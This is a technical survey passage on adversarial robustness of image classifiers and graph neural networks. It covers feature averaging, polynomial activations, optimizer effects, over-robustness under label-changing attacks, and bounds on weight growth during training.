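*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) identifies what the fragile network learns when it is trained by gradient descent with finite steps on similar data with exactly orthogonal cluster centres. When the initial weights are random and very small, every neuron that contributes to the positive class ends up pointing along the average of the positive cluster centres, and every neuron that contributes to the negative class ends up pointing along the average of the negative ones.

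Four clusters are enough to see the effect. Leave out the noise and put the centres at distance 10 from the origin, each on its own axis:

- **Positive class:** $\mu_1=(10,0,0,0)$ and $\mu_2=(0,10,0,0)$.
- **Negative class:** $\mu_3=(0,0,10,0)$ and $\mu_4=(0,0,0,10)$.

The average of the positive centres is $(5,5,0,0)$, and that of the negative centres is $(0,0,5,5)$. Up to a constant factor, the averaging network computes

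$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3+x_4).$$

It outputs $+10$ on both positive centres and $-10$ on both negative ones, so its clean accuracy is perfect. Now let an attacker start from $\mu_1$, lower the first two coordinates by $a$ and raise the last two by $a$. The output becomes

$$(10-2a)-2a=10-4a,$$

which reaches zero at $a=2.5$. The attacked input is $(7.5,-2.5,2.5,2.5)$, and the change has length $\sqrt{4\times2.5^2}=5$.

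A classifier that treats the clusters separately can compare the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the larger of $x_3$ and $x_4$. On the attacked input, it compares 7.5 with 2.5 and still classifies it correctly. An attacker has to move the input halfway to a negative centre to fool this classifier, for instance to $(5,0,5,0)$, a distance of $\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$.

Every coordinate the attack changes helps push the averaging network toward the wrong class. With $k$ clusters, half of them in each class, the attack needs a total change of size $10/\sqrt k$. This falls from 5 with four clusters to 1 with 100, while the classifier that keeps the clusters apart still withstands changes of almost 7.07.

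Li and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of training steps, when clean accuracy is already nearly perfect. Robust accuracy at that point is nearly zero against attacks of length on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$.

### Finer labels as a remedy

The labels in this task do not distinguish between clusters in the same class. Li and colleagues therefore label each training input with its cluster, train a network to recognize all $k$ clusters, and add up the probabilities of the clusters in each class to get a two-class prediction. They prove that each neuron then aligns with a single cluster centre and that the resulting classifier withstands input changes of order $\sqrt d$.

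Finer labels alone do not guarantee this outcome. Li and colleagues construct another network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but mixes the centres of each class, and it is as fragile as the earlier one. Gradient descent does not converge to this network, so its implicit bias favours robustness when training uses cluster labels.

They tested both parts of the argument on real images. To look for averaging, they replaced the final layer of a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 with a two-layer ReLU network, then trained the new part on either the ten usual classes or two groups of five. With two labels, each neuron's weights pointed about equally towards the average features of each of the five classes in its group, whereas with ten labels the weights pointed mainly towards those of one class.

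To test robustness, they trained ResNet-18s from scratch on the same two-group task and on MNIST, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. A network trained with two labels learns only that a handwritten 7 is odd, while one trained with ten labels learns that the digit is a 7, and the network's scores for the five odd digits are then added to give a score for "odd". Under PGD attacks of increasing Euclidean length, the networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both datasets.

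This supports the theory's prediction, but ten labels also contain more information than two, which could help in ways unrelated to averaging. CIFAR-10 normally has ten labels, and networks with standard training still have about 0% robust accuracy on it at 8/255, so any practical gain would have to come from labels finer than the usual classes. Li and colleagues point to earlier work in which labels for object parts made recognition systems more robust.

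### A changed activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two labels and change the neurons instead. They replace ReLU with a polynomial version,

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}},$$

which is the ordinary ReLU without a bias when $p=1$. A larger $p$ reduces a neuron's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

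This matters early in training. When the initial weights are very small, the neurons rotate before they grow. A positive neuron turns towards a weighted sum of the positive centres that activate it, with each centre weighted in proportion to $\cos^{p-1}$ of its angle to the neuron. Suppose a neuron in the four-cluster example starts in the direction $(0.8,0.6,0,0)$. With $p=1$, both positive centres have equal weight, so the neuron turns towards their average, $(1,1,0,0)$. With $p=3$, the weights are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36. This target leans further towards $\mu_1$ than the neuron's current 0.8 to 0.6, so the neuron turns towards $\mu_1$.

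If different neurons learn all four centres, the network with $p=3$ computes $x_1^3+x_2^3-x_3^3-x_4^3$, with negative coordinates counted as zero. The attack that reduced the averaging network's output to zero leaves this network's output at about $+391$. Like the classifier that compares single coordinates, this network withstands any change shorter than 7.07.

In 2024 the claim that training finds these networks was partly a conjecture. Li and colleagues proved the half about ordinary ReLU networks in their setting. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) later proved the other half, for $p>2$, though with a squared loss and carefully balanced small initial weights. The same paper proves that no classifier can withstand changes of $\sqrt2/2$ times the length of the centres without losing accuracy on a substantial share of inputs. In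 the four-cluster example this limit is 7.07, so ordinary training with the new activation comes close to the best possible robustness. The Bayes classifier is also nearly as robust as possible for these data, whereas in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues it fails under almost every attack.

Min and Vidal also tested the activation on MNIST's odd-or-even task and on Caltech256, a collection of photographs whose 256 classes they merged into ten arbitrary groups. For Caltech256, they trained only a small network on features from an existing ResNet. On both datasets, a larger $p$ gave more robust networks with slightly higher clean accuracy. On MNIST, however, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the mechanism was not quite the one in the theory. Min and Vidal suggest the gain came from more varied internal features.

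Both kinds of network have the same tendency to align with the data. This produces fragile averages with one activation function and robust detectors with another, so gradient descent does not inherently make networks fragile.

### Optimizers with equal accuracy and unequal robustness

If many solutions fit the data, different training algorithms may reach different ones. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared three common algorithms. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient on a small batch of examples. Adam and RMSProp are adaptive methods, which also divide each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its past gradients.

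Ma and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets without any defence and chose the learning rates that gave the best validation accuracy. Clean accuracy was similar for all three algorithms. The table shows accuracy on altered images, averaged over random noise, $\ell_2$ attacks and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The number in brackets is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change to its input.

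| Dataset | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77.97% (3.8) | 65.64% (5.8) | 63.54% (6.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 77.95% (3.8) | 67.60% (8.1) | 71.34% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.21% (26.8) | 57.71% (28.7) | 56.47% (37.8) |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.65% (40.4) | 45.25% (41.9) | 47.55% (41.7) |
| SVHN | 69.08% (22.7) | 65.60% (30.5) | 65.37% (28.3) |

Networks trained with SGD were the most robust on all seven datasets, and they led by more than 16 points on Caltech101. Experiments with vision transformers and an audio dataset gave consistent results.

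Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to patterns in the data that do not matter for the label. They split images into frequencies, from slow changes in brightness to fine checkerboards, and found that removing more than half of these frequencies from the training images barely affected clean accuracy. The training loss therefore does little to control how a network responds to those frequencies. Low-frequency noise harmed all the networks about equally, but higher-frequency noise did more damage to those trained with Adam and RMSProp.

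A linear model with three pixels shows how an optimizer can produce a fragile model. Suppose the pattern $(1,-2,1)$ never occurs in the data. Every gradient is then orthogonal to the pattern, as $(5,2,-1)$ is, since $5-4-1=0$. Gradient descent therefore leaves the model's weight on the pattern at its small initial value. Sign gradient descent, a simplified form of Adam and RMSProp, keeps only the signs of the gradient and steps along $(1,1,-1)$. This step is not orthogonal to the pattern, since $1-2-1=-2$, so it adds weight to the pattern. The added weight does not affect clean predictions, but an attacker can add the pattern to an input and change the output. In a simulation of such a model, sign gradient descent gave about 15% higher loss under attack than gradient descent, while both had almost no clean loss.

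The Lipschitz bounds are weaker evidence for this explanation, because on CIFAR-100 they differ by less than 4% between the optimizers, while robust accuracy differs by 8 to 10 points. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already constructed a learning problem in which SGD finds a more robust solution than adaptive methods under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The adaptive solution also does worse on clean data in that problem, so this example does not isolate robustness as the experiments of Ma and colleagues do.

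Judging by the CIFAR-10 scores, the attacks in these experiments were much weaker than the usual ones, so the choice of optimizer is no substitute for a defence.

### How far the argument reaches

In the cluster theorems, the fragile network and the robust one both have nearly perfect clean accuracy. Fragility in this setting comes from how the network was trained and is not required for accuracy. A different activation function, more detailed labels or another optimizer can therefore improve robustness without reducing clean accuracy. This does not hold for all data, and Min and Vidal cite tasks in which a trade-off is unavoidable.

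These theorems are far from covering real image classifiers. They apply to two-layer networks, and according to Vardi's survey, implicit bias is poorly understood for networks such as ResNets, whose shortcut connections break a key assumption. Results about the limit of gradient flow may also describe a state that practical training never reaches. Even for a linear classifier, the distance to the maximum-margin solution generally shrinks only like $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps. The theorem of Li and colleagues does not rely on training reaching its limit, but it requires the dimension to grow at least like $k^{10}$. This condition is probably stricter than necessary, because they observed averaging in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

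The size of the attacks is a further difficulty. In the four-cluster example and its larger versions, the averaging network fails after a change of $1/\sqrt k$ times the length of the input. A CIFAR-10 photograph of medium brightness has a Euclidean length of about 28, and the usual $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5. Averaging would make a network that fragile only if the data had about 3,000 clusters, which is close to the number of input dimensions. Subtracting the average image first would lower the number of clusters needed, but probably only to several hundred. Simple averaging of orthogonal clusters is therefore unlikely to explain the fragility of photograph classifiers by itself. Li and colleagues suspect, however, that deeper networks combine features in more complicated ways.

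The theorems also explain little about adversarial training. They show why standard training can miss a robust network that is equally accurate. If adversarial training found that network, clean accuracy would stay the same, but on CIFAR-10 it falls by several percentage points.

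## The view that attacks sometimes change the correct answer

Robust accuracy counts a changed prediction as an error, whatever the attacker did to the input. This is fair as long as no permitted change alters the correct label. If some do, a network can score well only by ignoring real differences between classes, and part of the measured trade-off comes from the test itself.

### Robustness to a real change of class

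Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 7 within the budget until people read it as a 4. Robust accuracy still uses the original label, 7, so it counts the correct answer, 4, as an error and accepts 7 as correct. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an input whose class has changed while the network's prediction has not. Research on graphs usually calls this failure to change the prediction "over-robustness".

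A classifier that gives every input the same label is the extreme case, because it misses every real change of class. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use this example to argue that the trade-off involves accuracy, sensitivity to changes that do not affect the correct label, and invariance to changes that do.

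Choosing a smaller budget does not fully solve the problem, because the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it alters what an image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. The change had a Euclidean length of 19, and random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A network that withstands every change of that length must give both photographs the same label, while one that withstands only shorter changes may still change its answer in response to harmless noise.

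Under a better measure of distance, an image would always be closer to images of its own class than to images of any other. Anyone could then classify images perfectly by comparing them with one example per class. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, change the definition of an attack instead. They treat the output of a reference classifier $g$ as the correct answer and allow only changes $\delta$ to the input $x$ for which $g(x+\delta)=g(x)$. If $g$ is the Bayes classifier, it has both the lowest clean error and the lowest adversarial error, so the trade-off disappears.

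They also prove that the usual definition gives the same result if some Bayes classifier keeps its prediction everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of almost every input. Without this margin, putting enough weight on robustness produces a classifier that is no longer Bayes optimal. In their example, the inputs fall in two squares, one with first coordinates between −3 and −1, where 30% of the labels are $+1$, and one with first coordinates between 1 and 3, where 70% are. A vertical line at 0 gives the lowest possible error, 30%, and has a margin of 1. Robust training kept the clean error at 30% for budgets up to 1, but larger budgets could raise it. This margin condition is weaker than the separation Yang and colleagues require, because it allows neighbouring inputs to have different labels.

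### A graph whose correct labels are known

People can check whether an altered digit is still a 7. It is much harder to see whether a paper with three false citations still belongs to reinforcement learning. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, therefore generated graphs for which they could compute the most probable label exactly. Their contextual stochastic block model adds nodes one at a time:

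1. Give the node one of two labels with equal probability.
2. Draw its features from a normal distribution centred on the mean for that label. The two means are $K$ standard deviations apart.
3. Link it to each earlier node with probability $p$ if their labels match and $q$ if they differ.

The training graphs have 1,000 nodes with 21 features each. With $p=0.63\%$ and $q=0.15\%$, a node has on average about 3.2 links to its own class and 0.7 to the other, as in Cora. $K$ controls how informative the features are about a node's class. At $K=1$, the Bayes classifier labels 68.4% of new nodes correctly from their features alone and 91.7% when it also uses the links. At $K=5$, the links hardly matter, since the classifier labels 99.3% correctly without them and 99.8% with them.

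For a new node with features $x$, the Bayes classifier adds up the evidence for each label. Leaving out the very small contribution of missing links, it computes

$$\log\frac{\Pr(y=+1\mid\text{data})}{\Pr(y=-1\mid\text{data})}\approx 2\mu^\top x+(n_+-n_-)\log\frac pq,$$

where $\mu$ and $-\mu$ are the class means and $n_+$ and $n_-$ count the node's neighbours with each label. One link is worth $\log 4.2\approx1.44$. At $K=1$ the features are worth only 0.5 on average.

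A node with label $+1$, three links to its own class, one link to the other class and average features has a total of $2\times1.44+0.5\approx3.4$. Adding two false links to the other class reduces the total to about 0.5, and adding a third reduces it to about −0.9. The most probable label is then $-1$, so a classifier that still predicts $+1$ is wrong. Gosch and colleagues prove that adding links to the other class or deleting links to the node's own class changes the Bayes label in the fewest steps possible for an attack on the links.

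The table gives the percentage of test nodes whose most probable label changes when an attacker adds links to the other class.

| Links added | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 5.1% |
| The node's degree | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 9.0% |
| The node's degree plus 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 24.8% |

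A node's degree is its number of links. An attacker with a budget of degree plus two can outnumber the original neighbours, even when all those neighbours share the node's label. At $K=1$ the features are rarely strong enough to outweigh the two extra links, so the label changes for 99.4% of nodes. Gosch and colleagues describe these percentages as lower bounds.

Some attacks on graphs must also preserve the overall distribution of degrees to stay unnoticed, but the correct labels can still change. An attacker can take a link between two reinforcement-learning papers and another between two genetic-algorithm papers, then swap their ends. Every paper keeps its number of links, but each link now connects papers on different topics. In experiments on a second kind of random graph, preserving the degree distribution made almost no difference to over-robustness. *AHSG* (2024), which proposes a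 new attack on GNNs, likewise concludes that neither a budget nor extra constraints on graph properties reliably preserve a graph's main meaning.

### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues define two kinds of altered graph. Let $f$ be the network, $g$ the Bayes classifier, $G$ the original graph and $\tilde G$ an altered graph within the budget. Both definitions require $f$ and $g$ to assign node $v$ the same class in $G$.

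- **Adversarial example:** $g(\tilde G)_v=g(G)_v$ but $f(\tilde G)_v\ne g(G)_v$. The correct label stays the same and the network changes its answer.
- **Over-robust example:** $g(\tilde G)_v\ne g(G)_v$ but $f(\tilde G)_v=g(G)_v$. The correct label changes and the network keeps its old answer.

To measure over-robustness, they count how many link changes the network withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree and average over the test nodes. This gives the conventional robustness $R(f)$. Counting only changes that preserve the Bayes label gives $R(f,g)$, and the share of over-robustness is

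$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

Suppose a network's prediction for a node stays the same after four false links are added, but the Bayes label changes at the third. Half of the network's robustness at that node is then over-robustness, because its prediction should have changed at the third link.

For a GCN at $K=0.5$, with a budget equal to the node's degree, 30.3% of the measured robustness was over-robustness. The share fell to 20.9% when Gosch and colleagues added label propagation, which spreads known labels along the links. Each round computes

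$$F^{t}=\alpha D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}F^{t-1}+(1-\alpha)Y,$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $D$ the diagonal matrix of degrees. $F^t$ contains each node's current label scores, and $Y$ contains the known labels, with the GCN's predicted probabilities for nodes without one. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the neighbours count. A new paper that mostly cites papers labelled "genetic algorithms" is thus pulled towards that topic, even if the GCN's own prediction differs.

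The 30.3% comes from a deliberately weak attack, which links a node to the members of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. Stronger attacks give much lower figures for the same GCN at $K=0.5$:

| Attack | How it chooses false links | GCN | GCN with label propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$-weak | Most similar nodes of the other class | 30.3% | 20.9% |
| DICE | Random nodes of the other class | 29.2% | 20.0% |
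| SGA | Gradients of a simplified substitute network | 16.9% | 6.2% |
| Nettack | Scores from a simplified substitute network | 11.4% | 3.6% |
| GR-BCD | Gradients of the attacked network itself | 7.6% | 1.9% |

A strong attack often fools the GCN before the correct label changes, so less of the measured robustness lies beyond the point where the label changes. The choice of attack also affects comparisons between methods. Under DICE, label propagation on its own is the least robust method by the conventional measure, but the most robust for $K\le0.5$ after correcting for changed labels. With the strongest attacks, the conventional and corrected rankings largely agree.

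The GCN's over-robustness also partly reflects how little it learned from the links. At $K=0.5$ its clean accuracy is 71.5%, against 90.3% for the Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier and label propagation use the neighbours' known labels, whereas the GCN uses only their features, which reveal little at this $K$. Adding label propagation raises the GCN's clean accuracy to 86.1%. A simple network that ignores the links has 35.6% over-robustness under the weak attack, not far above the GCN's. These networks had no adversarial training, so the experiments do not show that defences cause over-robustness. Gosch and colleagues do, however, ask how much of the robustness that defences add is over-robustness.

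Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for a real citation graph. On Cora-ML, a GCN's prediction for the median paper with a single link stayed the same after more than ten links were added. In the synthetic graphs with $K\le3$, the Bayes label changes on average by the time the number of edits reaches the node's degree. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most robust predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust. Label propagation made such predictions less common and left test accuracy about the same (86.7%, compared with 87.1% without it). However, a paper's keywords may be enough to determine its topic regardless of what it cites, in which case keeping the prediction would be correct.

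### The theorem of no trade-off

Gosch and colleagues prove that optimal accuracy and optimal robustness are compatible when a classifier labels one new node that joins a fully labelled graph. Let $\mathcal L(f)$ be the probability that $f$ mislabels the new node, and let $\mathcal L^{\text{adv}}(f,g)$ and $\mathcal L^{\text{over}}(f,g)$ be the probabilities that the attacker can create an adversarial or an over-robust example for it. Suppose $g$ is the Bayes classifier and the set of available classifiers includes it. Then every solution of

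$$\min_f\ \mathcal L(f)+\lambda\big(\lambda_1\mathcal L^{\text{adv}}(f,g)+\lambda_2\mathcal L^{\text{over}}(f,g)\big)$$

is a Bayes classifier, for any nonnegative weights $\lambda,\lambda_1,\lambda_2$.

The proof is short. If $f=g$, an adversarial example would require $g$ to keep its answer and change it at the same time. An over-robust example would require the same, so both robust losses are zero. The Bayes classifier also has the lowest clean error by definition, so any less accurate classifier has a higher total. (The proof assumes that exact ties between labels have probability zero.)

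The conclusion follows almost directly from the choice of reference. The same argument would apply to the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, where the Bayes classifier has less than 1% robust accuracy by the usual formula. Under the new definition, an attacker who shifts all 900 weak features has changed the correct answer, so the Bayes classifier is correct to change its prediction.

This is a reasonable way to define correctness for the synthetic graphs, since the links are evidence about the label. It is harder to accept for photographs. If patterns that people cannot see help predict the label, the Bayes classifier uses them, and an invisible change to those patterns would count as a real change of class. Suggala and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that human vision is a Bayes classifier for images.

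Under the conventional definition of robustness, the conflict between clean and robust accuracy remains. An attacker whose budget equals a node's degree can delete all of the node's links. A classifier that never changes its prediction under such attacks must therefore give each node the label it would give without any links, so it can use only the node's features. At $K=1$ that limits clean accuracy to about 68.4%, compared with 91.7% for the Bayes classifier. Gosch and colleagues also say that full conventional robustness leads to worse generalization on these graphs.

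The theorem also does not address whether training can find the Bayes classifier, and the paper leaves open whether common GNNs can even represent it. Low robust loss does not guarantee accuracy either. A classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes label has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because both definitions cover only nodes that it labels correctly before any perturbation.

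### Digits that people read differently

For handwritten digits, people can supply the reference labels. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on MNIST that aims to change what people see and does not use any network:

1. Take a test digit, for example a 1, and choose another class, such as 7.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of that class slightly, which should not change how people read them.
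3. Find the resulting image closest to the original digit.
4. Move each pixel of the original towards that image, by at most $\varepsilon$.

They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, the usual MNIST budget, the automatic attack succeeded on 21% of digits and the manual one on 26%. At 0.4, the success rates were 37% and 88%.

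The next table compares ordinary robust accuracy with the share of successfully altered digits to which each network gave the same label as people. Binary-ABS is a defence that turns every pixel black or white before classifying the digit.

| Network | Robust accuracy, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | Agreement with people, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | Robust accuracy, $\varepsilon=0.4$ | Agreement with people, $\varepsilon=0.4$ |
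|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

All three networks agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. On altered digits that people read as a different number, the two defended networks did worse than the ordinary one, though the ordinary one was wrong on about half or more. These percentages come from only a few dozen images. Jacobsen and colleagues show that a defence like Binary-ABS fails because a 1 and an altered version that people read as a 4 can become identical once every pixel is made black or white.

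A certificate does not help if the correct label changes within the budget. One network was proven to keep the original, correct label for 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is valid, but for many of these digits it guarantees an answer that people consider wrong.

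The classes in MNIST look safely separated at a budget of 0.3, judging by the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. The altered digits lie between the classes, where the dataset has no images. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST has these gaps because its digits are centred, straightened and almost black and white. A network can therefore ignore some real differences between digits without losing accuracy on the test set.

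Such a network may rely on features that are too robust. The number of bright pixels, for instance, predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4 per pixel, but people do not recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on slightly rotated and shifted digits, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large attacks still did worse than an undefended one.

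In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried to train against both kinds of error. They tested a small convolutional network on ordinary digits, 100 digits attacked with PGD at 0.3, and 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Agreement with people on altered digits |
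|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, plus 500 digits relabelled by people | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adding the relabelled digits recovered more than half of the lost agreement but lowered accuracy under PGD by ten points. People had to supply the labels. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network on altered digits alone, its clean accuracy was 95.0% with labels from people but only 7.9% with labels from the attack algorithm. They conclude that the algorithm does not label the digits correctly.

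### Small changes that leave the label alone

Many successful attacks do not change the correct label. At $K=1$, one false link changes the most probable label of only 9.1% of nodes in the synthetic graphs. Under GR-BCD, only 3.9% of the GCN's measured robustness at that $K$ is over-robustness, because the attack usually fools the network before it changes the correct label. Gosch and colleagues stress that the same budgets allow both genuine adversarial examples and graphs whose correct label has changed.

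Suggala and colleagues prove that ordinary training can fail even when the attacker must preserve the Bayes label. In one of their examples, all but $k$ of the $d$ input coordinates are always zero in the data. The reference Bayes classifier ignores these unused coordinates, but gradient descent never changes their random initial weights. The weights have no effect on unaltered inputs, so clean accuracy does not suffer, but an attacker can fool the trained classifier on at least 95% of inputs by changing each coordinate by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{d-k}$.

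In photographs, the changes known to alter the correct class are mostly larger than the usual limit. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet limit, that makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. They also cite a human study in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, misled people. Networks and people can still disagree within the usual limit. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports marked mismatches between human judgments and ImageNet models built to withstand changes of 4/255, but because it compares existing models, it cannot show that robust training caused the mismatches.

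Changed labels are even less likely to explain the accuracy lost at very small budgets. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy even at a budget of 2/255. A change of that size moves each colour value by less than 1% of its range, which is very unlikely to change the correct label from cat to dog.

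## Whether longer training makes networks less robust

A network's robust accuracy can peak partway through training and then fall, while its clean accuracy holds steady or keeps rising. Ennadir and colleagues found this pattern on citation graphs with standard training and attributed it to growing weights. Adversarially trained networks for photographs show a similar decline, but it disappears when the training set is large enough. Overfitting therefore explains the decline on photographs better than the number of epochs does, and it may also explain the decline on graphs.

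### A bound on the weights after t epochs

Ennadir and colleagues, who presented their work at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, begin with how far gradient descent can move the weights. Let $W_t$ be the weight matrix of one layer after $t$ epochs, with one gradient step per epoch, and let $W_*$ be the local minimum of the training loss $\ell$ that it converges to. They assume that the loss is $L$-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the change in the weights. The gradient is zero at $W_*$, so

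$$\|\nabla \ell(W_t)\|\le L\,\|W_t-W_*\|.$$

Each step subtracts the gradient times the learning rate $\eta$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|W_t\|\le\|W_{t-1}\|+\eta L\,\|W_{t-1}-W_*\|\le(1+\eta L)\,\|W_{t-1}\|+\eta L\,\|W_*\|.$$

They also assume that $\eta$ is at most $1/L$, so the factor $1+\eta L$ is at most 2. Repeating the inequality $t$ times gives

$$\|W_t\|\le 2^t\,\|W_0\|+2^{t+1}\,\|W_*\|.$$

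The rest of the argument turns this limit on the weights into a limit on the damage an attack can do. Common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh never increase the distance between two inputs. A layer can therefore magnify a change by at most the norm of its weight matrix, and a network with $T$ layers by at most the product of the $T$ norms. Let $P$ be the product of the $T$ weight limits above. Ennadir and colleagues derive these limits on how far an attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can move the network's output:

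| Network | What the attacker alters | Limit on the change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Input | $\varepsilon P$ |
| GCN | Node features | $\varepsilon P\sum_u \hat w_u$ |
| GCN | Links | $\varepsilon P\,\lVert X\rVert\,(1+TP)$ |
| GIN | Node features | $P\,(b\,T\,d_{\max}+\varepsilon)$ |

A graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up the features of a node's neighbours without dividing by the number of links. $X$ is the matrix of node features, $b$ is an upper limit on its norm, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of links at any node. For each node $u$, $\hat w_u$ is the sum of the weights of all walks of $T-1$ links that start at $u$. In a two-layer GCN, these walks are single links. If every paper in Cora had the same number of links, the sum of $\hat w_u$ over all papers would be 2,708, the number of papers.

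The limit for altered links contains $P$ twice because a false link affects the sum over neighbours in every layer. The GIN limit is loose, since it stays above zero even when $\varepsilon=0$ and the attacker can change nothing.

All four limits rise with the size of the initial weights and with the number of epochs. When the initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution, a larger mean or variance raises the expected limit. Ennadir and colleagues conclude that small initial weights and fewer epochs should make a network more robust. But they add that a network that starts with all weights at zero learns badly, and one that stops training too early has low clean accuracy.

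### Why a rising bound does not show rising risk

An upper bound can rise while the quantity it limits stays the same or falls. For example, suppose each weight matrix in a plain two-layer network has norm 0.5 at the start and norm 1 at convergence, and $\eta L=0.01$. At convergence the product of the norms is 1, so an input change of length $\varepsilon$ moves the output by at most $\varepsilon$. After 300 epochs, the number Ennadir and colleagues used in their experiments, the published formula gives a bound of about $10^{181}\,\varepsilon$.

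They note that $(1+\eta L)^t$ can replace $2^t$. Solving the recursion exactly gives

$$\|W_t\|\le(1+\eta L)^t\big(\|W_0\|+\|W_*\|\big)-\|W_*\|,$$

which is 28.7 for each layer in the example and about 820 for the product. This is far better than $10^{181}$ but still 820 times the value at convergence. Ennadir and colleagues also say that the growth is roughly linear in $t$ when the learning rate is small. That holds only while $t\eta L$ is well below 1. In the example it is 3, and the linear formula gives 4 where the true factor is 19.8.

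The bound is so loose because the derivation allows every gradient step to push the weights directly away from zero. Real steps usually lead towards a minimum. If the loss is convex, a step with $\eta\le1/L$ never increases the distance to the minimum, and therefore

$$\|W_t\|\le\|W_0-W_*\|+\|W_*\|\le\|W_0\|+2\,\|W_*\|$$

for every $t$. In the example this limits each norm to 2.5 and the product to 6.25, after one epoch or after a million.

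Ennadir and colleagues prove a related result for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction. The limit for one layer is then

$$(1-\mu/L)^t\,\|W_0\|+2\,\|W_*\|,$$

which falls as training continues. Whether the bound rises or falls with the number of epochs thus depends on what one assumes about the loss. They conclude that a convex loss would help robustness. However, the training loss of a network with several layers is not convex in its weights, so this result does not describe real networks either. It does show that the exponential growth comes from the method of proof. Once the influence of the initial weights has faded, only the final weights matter, and some architectures limit those directly by keeping the weights orthonormal.

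The derivation has two other weaknesses. It treats each layer separately, but the gradient for one layer also depends on the weights of the others, so it may not be zero when only that layer has reached its final value. It also assumes that a minimum exists at finite weights. The usual cross-entropy loss has no such minimum on data that the network can fit perfectly, so the weights keep growing, as in the theorems on implicit bias. Weight norms may well increase during training, but this proof gives no useful estimate of how much.

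Even an exact formula for the change in output would not determine robust accuracy. Suppose a GCN with ReLU activations and no biases gives the reinforcement-learning paper from Cora a score of 3 for its own topic and 2 for genetic algorithms. A false citation changes the scores to 2.8 and 2.2, which moves the output by 0.28. Multiplying both weight matrices by 10 makes every score 100 times as large, so the same false citation moves the output by 28. The network's predictions stay the same, however, and so does its robust accuracy. If the output consists of probabilities instead of scores, no attack can move it by more than $\sqrt2$, so any limit above that is uninformative.

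The bound also rises from the first epoch, but measured robust accuracy starts low and improves for a while. The evidence that longer training makes networks less robust therefore comes from the experiments.

### Robust accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer during training

Ennadir and colleagues trained a GCN with two graph layers and 16 hidden units on Cora and CiteSeer. They used standard training with a learning rate of 0.01 and repeated each experiment ten times. After every epoch, they measured clean accuracy and accuracy under attacks that altered at least 10% of the edges.

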